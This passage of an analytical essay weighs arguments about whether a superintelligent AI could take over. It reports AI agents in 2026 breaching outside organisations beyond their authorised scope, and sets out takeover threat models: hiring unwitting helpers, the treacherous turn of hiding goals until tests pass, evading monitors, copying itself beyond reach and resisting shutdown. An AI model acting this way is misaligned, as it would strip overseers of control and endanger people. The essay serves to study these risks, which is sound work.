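| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Almost half of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with a quarter to a third for the human groups. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The models included ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and developers have since released stronger ones.

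The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. So it might have less of an advantage on the phone, where it would have to speak at a pace people can follow. But an AI no better than champion debaters could still hold millions of conversations at once.

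Persuading someone to change their opinion of a policy or give to charity is much easier than persuading them to help an AI take over. People who suspected the AI's plan might also report it. If each person it approached had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be about 37 per cent with 1,000 people and below 1 per cent with 5,000. Openly recruiting many people would therefore be risky. Hiring them for jobs that looked ordinary would be much safer, because they would have nothing suspicious to report.

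The helpers must also be able to do the work. The evidence on this is less alarming, although researchers collected it to study a different danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the first in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which examined whether chatbots would help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse.

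In one study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but no chatbots. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

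AI did seem to help people get further through the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that it made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial suggests that the models didn't turn beginners into experts, but the results are also consistent with the models doubling a beginner's chances. People in both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

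The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show what newer models would do. It also tested beginners who were trying to learn from a chatbot, while an AI with money could hire experienced technicians and give each of them a small part of the job without telling them the overall purpose. That would avoid much of the problem the beginners had, but the AI would still need a plan that worked when other people carried it out.

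## Would the AI be too narrow to carry out such a plan?

To make a plan that works when other people carry it out, the AI would have to understand chemistry, money, computer security and people's motives, and change the plan when something went wrong. Critics doubt that any one system will have this range of abilities. Some expect AI to remain a collection of tools with no goals of their own. Others expect systems that are brilliant at certain tasks and hopeless at others, or think that language models can never become generally competent.

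These critics are saying that developers may never build the AI that premise 1 describes, or that the AIs they do build will be less dangerous than their most impressive results suggest. Neither claim shows a fault in the conditional argument, because a superintelligence is by definition not narrow.

### Tools with no goals

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend donations to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his complaints was that the institute's researchers simply assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

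A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, works out which action would score best on some measure and reports the answer, while an agent also takes the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into following it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out and build an AI that is indifferent to people but only reports answers. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all the software of the time, and that people should expect the same of advanced AI.

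Drexler, who had earlier proposed molecular nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the whole AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The report describes "comprehensive AI services" that translate, design, plan and develop further services. Together they could do whatever people expect of a superintelligence, and could make AI research faster and faster, without any one system pursuing a broad goal of its own. Agents would be one product among many. By the time anyone could easily build an agent that rewrites itself, superintelligent services would already exist, and some of them might help to contain it.

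Drexler warns that even in this world, the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that researchers still need to study when a system of services might start to behave like one. Since 2019, developers have mostly trained one large model on a huge range of material and then adapted it to many jobs, instead of building a new system for each. This is consistent with Drexler's argument that a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task. But a model that provides a narrow service can often do much broader work if someone changes its instructions. For example, a model that translates contracts can usually also write software and plan a journey.

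### Why people build agents anyway

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents in any competitive market. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, and a rival who removes the person has no such limit. The person may also introduce errors. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes on the other side, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

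Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. And since an agent can restrict itself to giving advice, the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument seems right if the agent has had enough training to know when acting is useful. But it doesn't show how large the advantage is, or that a careful buyer would think it worth the danger.

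Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that the remedy would be security measures to stop them, and that people reckless enough to build such agents wouldn't bother with theories of friendly goals. This may be good advice, but in giving it he concedes that people could still build agents even if safe tools were available.

So far the market has favoured agents, as Gwern argued it would. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power.

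Yudkowsky and Soares go further on their book's companion website, where *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its makers intend. Besides o1-preview's escape from a broken test, it cites an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both models showed initiative, but on tasks that someone had set, and an AI can act without supervision for hours and still stop when the job is done.

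A tool might also recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources the owner controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let it make the decisions. The owner could refuse, but would be turning down what looked like the best available plan.

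Even a tool that never acts can be dangerous if an agent can use it. An agent that is good at planning may be poor at predicting how a protein folds, but it can send a specification to a protein-design program, which has no plans of its own, and read the result. So critics can't establish that AI is safe by showing that each system is too narrow on its own. The combination would still have limits, since the agent must know what to ask for and recognise a bad answer without the program's help.

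### A long plan and its weakest step

Long plans are fragile even when every step is easy, because small risks add up. A plan of 100 independent steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, has about a 37 per cent chance of working. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

This assumes that a single mistake ruins everything. People who start companies make mistakes every week and correct most of them. If each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, and the AI notices and repairs a share r of its errors in time, the chance of success is

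P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that repairs nine errors in ten can therefore carry out a plan ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same odds of success. Current systems are getting better at repairing their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, attributes models' progress on long tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

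Some errors can't be repaired, such as sending an incriminating message to someone who reports it. If five of the plan's 100 steps allow only one attempt and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while nine in ten errors in the other 95 steps can be repaired, the plan's chance of success drops from 90 per cent to about 30 per cent. Perfecting the other 95 steps would raise it only to 33 per cent. Uneven ability therefore matters a lot in a long plan, and an AI that keeps misjudging whom to trust would gain little from being even better at chemistry.

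However, the AI would choose its own plan, so it could avoid tasks it does badly or pay a person to do them, as long as it knew what it was bad at. Its uneven ability would remain an obstacle only if every workable plan included a task it could neither do nor pay someone else to do. Keeping a large secret from people for years could plausibly be such a task.

### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar reasoning against language models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argued that each token has some chance of introducing an error that derails the answer, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. He also holds that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world works. A small child takes in far more data through the eyes than a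 language model is trained on in text. LeCun thinks machines will need to learn from that kind of visual data before they can predict the results of their actions and plan properly.

The argument from tokens is weaker now than when it was first made, because it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model can write "that can't be right" and start again, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. Models trained to reason at length usually do better on hard problems when they write more, whereas the formula with no repairs predicts that they would do worse.

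LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. A model trained on every laboratory manual may still be unable to explain why a particular reaction keeps failing on a humid day. But today's agents are no longer trained only on text. Developers also reward them for completing tasks, let them use software and often give them images, so it's unclear how much of his criticism still applies to them. He also expects machines to surpass people eventually, by a different method. If he is right, the AI in premise 1 will arrive later and work differently, but neither difference makes it more likely to care about people.

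### How reliable are current systems?

The best-known measure of how much an AI can do by itself is METR's 50 per cent time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They then have an AI attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty in human hours, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

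An AI would need better than even odds at each stage to finish a long plan. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's time horizons at both 50 and 80 per cent success. For comparison, the last column below shows what the 80 per cent horizon would be if an AI had a constant risk of failure per minute of work. It would then be log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with constant risk |
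|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

The measured 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than a constant risk would produce, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. For example, METR put GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the mixed tasks but not with the ones it always fails. Persistence is therefore less likely to get an AI through a long plan, and the calculation above, which treats steps as independent, is a poor model of how AIs fail.

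The horizon estimates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

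METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to mark them. OpenAI has published estimates from its own research, where tasks are messier. In October 2026 its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring a training run, 35 per cent for launching one and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, with no human help and with success on each independent of the others, the agents would complete it about 7 per cent of the time. Making them perfect at monitoring would raise that to 9 per cent, while doubling their success at the coding would raise it to 14 per cent.

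The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80 per cent horizon for real tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He puts it at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects the messiness of real work.

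Newer models are more consistent on some professional tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5 per cent of a set of financial analysis questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would have answered 91 per cent correctly on each attempt. Or the model may always get some questions right and regularly fail others.

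AI models' clearest weakness is judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

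Newsroom America gives a reason why this weakness might last. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new line of research. A secret plan to take power would require many such decisions, and an AI couldn't practice it thousands of times and be scored on each attempt. It might still learn enough from ordinary business, politics and fiction to do well, and nobody knows how far skill at checkable tasks will carry over to these decisions.

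For now, people make up for much of what AI systems lack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation which found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, mostly by assisting human researchers who remained in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. An indifferent AI could likewise use human judgement for the parts of its plan that looked harmless, but it couldn't ask its designers whether the whole plan was likely to fool them.

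## Would its designers notice the danger in time?

An AI that planned a catastrophe could succeed only if nobody noticed in time to stop it. Defenders of the argument expect little or no warning. They think an AI might go from harmless to overwhelming in days or weeks, before anyone could study it, or might deliberately behave well until it was strong enough to win. Critics expect AIs' abilities to grow more gradually, so designers would catch weaker AIs misbehaving first. In 2026 companies caught some of their AIs misbehaving, though in several cases only well after the event.

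### An intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine was cleverer than any person. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as an open question that depends on whether each improvement an AI makes to itself helps it find further improvements that are at least as large.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. Similar arithmetic works for self-improvement. If each improvement makes possible k more of the same size, a single improvement eventually produces a total of

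1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.8, the improvements never add up to more than 5 times the first one, so the AI soon stalls. If k is 1.2, the twentieth improvement after the first is 38 times as large as the first.

Yudkowsky says the result might be a fizzle if k is below one, a combustion if k is slightly above one, or an explosion if k is far above one. In a fizzle, discoveries get harder so quickly that millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one of them. In a combustion, AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, and no single AI does more than a tiny part of the research. In an explosion, one AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computers, and soon far surpasses everyone else. One of his arguments for an explosion is that evolution didn't need exponentially more effort to produce each large gain in our ancestors' brainpower.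 He adds that an AI could use what it learned to give itself a bigger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do.

The time designers have to react also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. In the Chicago reactor, each fission caused an average of only 1.0006 more, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. An AI that needed a new chip factory for each round of improvement would give people years to react, whereas one that only had to rewrite its code might give them hours.

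Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer of uranium bricks would make the reaction sustain itself. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation for AI. He uses the reactor only as an illustration and doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn could surprise designers even if AI's abilities grew slowly. In his 2014 book, he imagines years in which AIs that drive vehicles and do other jobs sometimes cause accidents. Each investigation finds that a cleverer system would have avoided the mistake, so people conclude that cleverer AI is safer. They then test a far more capable system in isolation, see that it behaves well, and release it. Greater ability did make the weak systems safer, but a system clever enough to understand the test has a reason to pass it whatever its goals are.

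Passing tests is much weaker evidence of safety if an indifferent AI can hide its indifference. Suppose designers think an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being indifferent to people, and suppose an AI with good goals would pass every test. If an indifferent AI would fail each test 30 per cent of the time, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that this one is indifferent to under 3 per cent. If it can hide its indifference well enough to fail only 1 per cent of the time, ten passes reduce the chance only to about 47 per cent.

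An AI that tries to deceive its designers and fails should appear before one that can deceive them perfectly. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with a fair chance of getting caught would know the risk and wouldn't try. But that assumes the AI can judge its own skill accurately. An overconfident AI would give itself away, and so might one that didn't think about getting caught.

An AI's situation also affects how early it would strike. In the earlier example, an AI that gained little from peaceful work would attempt a takeover at any odds of success above 10 per cent. If its odds rose gradually from 8 to 12 per cent, it would abruptly stop cooperating and rebel, but it would probably fail, alerting people to the danger. An AI that gained nearly as much from peaceful work as from control would wait for odds above 90 per cent, so its first attempt would probably succeed. The treacherous turn is therefore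 most dangerous in an AI that is patient or already doing well. If there were many AIs with different goals, some of the less patient ones would probably strike too early, unless they saw others fail and learned to wait.

### The case for gradual progress

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that designers will see warning signs in weaker systems. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, he argues that AIs will improve themselves by doing research much as people do, and will get better at it gradually. He sees no special threshold at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He expects other AIs to have transformed human research or killed people in "more boring ways" before any AI can invent molecular nanotechnology and defeat humanity with it.

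He doubts that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited. Developers train AIs to do impressive things, so an AI that held back would score badly, and training would tend to adjust it until it stopped holding back. An AI that can design nanomachines should therefore come after one that visibly did something slightly less impressive.

This argument works well for abilities but much less well for goals. An indifferent AI could do its best on every task while waiting for a chance to take over. Christiano himself agrees that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well helps them keep their influence. Designers might therefore have years of warning that an AI was becoming powerful without any warning that it was indifferent.

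He answers that researchers can study deception before it becomes deadly. He accepts that designers have to get things right the first time they run an AI that could destroy them. But he thinks Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models that misbehave in known ways and try to detect the misbehavior. AIs that speed up AI research should also speed up safety research.

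Christiano's version of gradual progress is still very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now, so people could hardly miss it. Even so, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in AI ability, at about one in three. He also expects the world to become unrecognisable years, or possibly only months, after an AI first has a large impact, and he thinks AIs might seize power abruptly, leaving people little chance to resist.

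Yudkowsky expects economic growth to look ordinary until the end, because regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AIs from changing the economy much, and a sufficiently strong one wouldn't need anyone's permission. He also argues that a weaker predecessor can exist without giving useful warning. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a reaction existed before the first one that could, but only an hour before.

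Collier complains that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the belief in a sudden jump two sentences in its introduction and no defence, though much of the book depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier replies that continuous progress, even if fast, would give people more than one. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that they have spent years in that range.

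Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. He is partly right. However slowly AIs improve, one of them will be the first that could win, and the treacherous turn explains why it might look safe beforehand. But Collier is right that this isn't enough to justify his near-certainty. If designers spend years working with AIs only a little weaker than that one, they will have many chances to find and fix faults, and the book would need to explain why every attempt would fail.

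### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress could accelerate without more researchers or computing power. Discoveries usually get harder as a field advances. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if better AI speeds up research enough to offset this, but otherwise it slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. Even full automation of AI research therefore wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong.

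They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In simplified form, progress accelerates by itself when

r × b × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The factor b is the fractional gain in research effort from one more index point. The factor c measures how strongly more efficient algorithms raise the index. It is about 6.5, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. To keep up the pace, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by about 1 per cent, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

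The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

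But the return may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent return would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody knows how the gain was spread. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening. As a sign of this, they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

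Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace, although its engineers feel four times as productive. These can both be true if most of the engineers' extra work ends up waiting for something else, such as computers to run experiments on. If the pace has less than doubled over those 16 points, each point has raised it by less than about 4.4 per cent on average, which is less than a third of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

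The best score on Epoch AI's index has also risen fairly steadily since April 2024, by about 14 to 16 points a year, which is nearly twice as fast as before. For example, it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If an intelligence explosion were already under way, the score should be rising faster and faster. Developers were also adding staff and chips very quickly over this period, so the steady rise is not evidence that AI could keep up the pace by itself.

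A steady line is much weaker evidence about what comes next. Fermi pulled out his control rod in six-inch steps, and the neutron count rose and levelled off after each one until, after the last, it kept rising. Anyone watching only the count would have had little idea how close that step was. Fermi knew because he understood how k changed as the rod came out. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish data, such as their spending on running AI for research, that would help people make a similar estimate of the strength of the AI feedback loop. Without such data, outsiders might not learn of an explosion until after it had started.

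AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement, which would limit any acceleration. If a program already runs at half the speed a chip theoretically allows, AI can at most double its speed. Progress might then be fast for a while and stall when it reached the parts that AI can't help with. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI's ability is more likely to accelerate at work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, than at all work. The economy might then show little sign of the acceleration, and the warning that Christiano expects from world output might not come, even if ability grew gradually.

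*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a case in which AI research drives a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, each day brings as much progress as 20 days at the ordinary rate. During a six-week investigation, technology would advance by more than two years of ordinary progress.

### How long did it take to notice in 2026?

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted against outside organisations in ways their developers hadn't authorised. The dates in this table give a rough idea of how quickly people notice such actions. In the last case, unlike the others, OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before a planned release.

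| Case | When it happened | Who found out, and when | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, with detailed reports on 26 August |
| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | August at the earliest |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |
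| GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope | Internal tests before a planned October release | OpenAI, during those tests | 28 September |

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place during a test of the agents' computer-security skills. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the intrusion. Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

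Nine days is quick compared with the other incidents. The delay at the Medicare portal was six to eleven weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of it. Anthropic disclosed its breaches three to four months after the earliest one, though it may have known about them for some of that time. One of its models had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

Once people noticed the invented 60-day plan from the start of this report, they needed 20 days to stop it. If they noticed it after nine days, they would stop it on day 29, with a month to spare. If they noticed it after 44 days, the shortest possible delay in the Medicare case, they would need until day 64, four days too late. Plans that depend on building a first replicator or an army of robots would take much longer, so people who could detect them within a few months might still have time. An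 AI that needed only to copy itself somewhere safe would be much harder to catch, because it could do so in the time it took the agents to attack Hugging Face.

These delays are probably shorter than is typical, because a delay can be measured only once someone has discovered the act. The delay for any undiscovered act is still growing. Hugging Face also had good reason to notice an intruder, whereas many steps in a patient takeover, such as earning money or hiring people for ordinary jobs, would have no victim to investigate them.

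On the other hand, the incidents are the kind of early warning Christiano predicted. AIs far too weak to take over the world did something alarming, and people found out and investigated. The developers then paused some of their work. The agents didn't behave like Bostrom's patient schemer, which would have avoided any act that might make its designers suspicious.

They weren't necessarily indifferent to people either. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test would be scored. Anthropic's breaches happened in tests that had been set up wrongly. These explanations may well be correct, but they resemble the ones in Bostrom's story, where every accident has an ordinary cause and people then build something more capable. To benefit from a warning, designers have to find the fault that matters, which may be deeper than the one that caused the incident.

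GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that designers would notice the danger in time. According to Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI shelved the planned public release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

But a model can still act while its developer withholds it from the public. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened while the companies were testing their models. A superintelligence might need only one chance to do serious harm, so a test that shows an AI is dangerous is useful only if the AI can't do such harm during the test.

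### From weak systems to strong ones

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think catching weak AIs is much evidence that designers could catch strong ones. Kraus describes them as arguing that an AI designers can test without dying is in a different situation from one that could kill them. Expecting the same methods to work on both is, in their view, like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they never clearly explain why there should be such a sharp divide between the two. He suggests they may be thinking of the jump from chimpanzees to humans, whose brains are only a few times larger.

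Christiano responds to that comparison by arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for doing science or building machines, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. Developers do select AIs for usefulness, so they should get useful AIs at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a fairly small design change can bring a huge range of new abilities at once. He is right that this can happen, but a single example from evolution is weak evidence that it will happen in AI, where researchers have been measuring steady gains for years.

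Designers could miss the danger even without a sudden jump in general ability, because they learn from the AIs they catch, and these are disproportionately the ones that hide badly or don't try to hide. To use invented numbers, if monitors catch 95 per cent of harmful acts by careless AIs and 20 per cent of those by careful ones, and each kind commits 100 such acts, designers will see 95 acts by careless AIs and 20 by careful ones, and conclude that carelessness is the main problem. If they then train their AIs until the alarms stop, the AIs may have become safe or may only have learned to hide their harmful acts.

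Designers could partly check whether their monitors work by testing them on AIs whose goals they already know. If researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal can find it, that is some evidence that their methods would also find one that arose by accident. The evidence gets weaker as the AI being monitored becomes more capable than the ones used in the tests. If progress is gradual, this gap in capability could stay small, provided the designers repeat the test for each new model and wait for the results.

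Christiano doesn't assume that the designers would notice the danger in time. He points out that companies can probably build valuable AI products without working out how to give an AI the right goals, so nothing will force them to work it out before it is too late. He also doubts that any single event will persuade everyone of the danger. A company could see every warning described here and still decide that its next model was worth the risk.

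## Could its designers stop it once they had noticed?

The designers could stop a dangerous AI by switching it off if they knew where it was running, no copy was running anywhere else, they were willing to accept the losses from shutting it down, and nobody depended on it too heavily to do without it. An AI acting to keep itself running could try to undermine any of these conditions, but some of them might fail even if it did nothing.

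### What switching it off requires

A company that runs an AI in its own data centres can stop every copy at once, if it has kept a way to do so. Stopping only the dangerous copies is harder. OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents attacking Hugging Face were probably its own. A company that can't tell which copies are misbehaving has to stop all of them, including the ones its customers are using.

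Once a copy is running on someone else's machines, its designers no longer control the switch. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). People would then have to remove copies faster than the AI made new ones. If the copies doubled every day and people removed 40 per cent of them, the number would change each day by a factor of

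2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2

so it would still grow by 20 per cent a day. If people removed 60 per cent, it would shrink by 20 per cent a day, and clearing a million copies would take about two months.

The size of today's best models would make such an AI easier to stop. A hijacked home computer can send spam or guess passwords, but it can't run a model that needs a rack of specialised chips. An AI directing a botnet would probably have to run in a data centre, and there are far fewer data centres to search than home computers. This protection would disappear if someone, or the AI itself, fitted the same ability into a much smaller model.

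Designers who can stop an AI may still decide not to. Suppose that shutting a model down would cost a company $1 billion, and its engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that an alarm is real. If a disaster would cost the company $50 billion, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $500 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would keep the model running. But if the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the expected cost to everyone is $10 billion, ten times the cost of shutting down, so everyone else would want the company to act on the alarm.

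A shutdown also does more harm as people come to rely on the AI. In the Sable story, switching it off would have ended treatment for everyone with the virus. More ordinary dependence could cause similar problems, since a hospital that has replaced its schedulers with an AI can't rehire them immediately. The hospital could keep an older system ready and practise using it, as hospitals already do with backup generators. But that takes money and staff, and it looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong.

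### Would an AI accept being switched off?

An AI with almost any long-term goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, so researchers have looked for designs that remove that reason. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its designers try to correct it or switch it off. They tried to find a way to adjust an AI's utility function so that it would allow a shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

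The designers would have difficulty deciding how much the AI should value being shut down. Suppose it expects 100 units of value from finishing its work. If shutdown is worth 0, the AI has reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 200, the AI has reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by frightening them. If shutdown is worth exactly 100, the AI has no preference.

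According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this kind of balance was the best Soares and his colleagues could achieve. It falls short because an AI with no preference about the button has no reason to maintain it. If maintaining it took any effort, the AI would let it break. The AI also wouldn't bother to give a button to any new AI it built.

Also in 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods still arrive at the behaviour they would have learned without interruptions, as long as people limit how often they interrupt. So stopping an AI during training needn't teach it to avoid being stopped. But a capable planner would still have a reason to avoid shutdown later.

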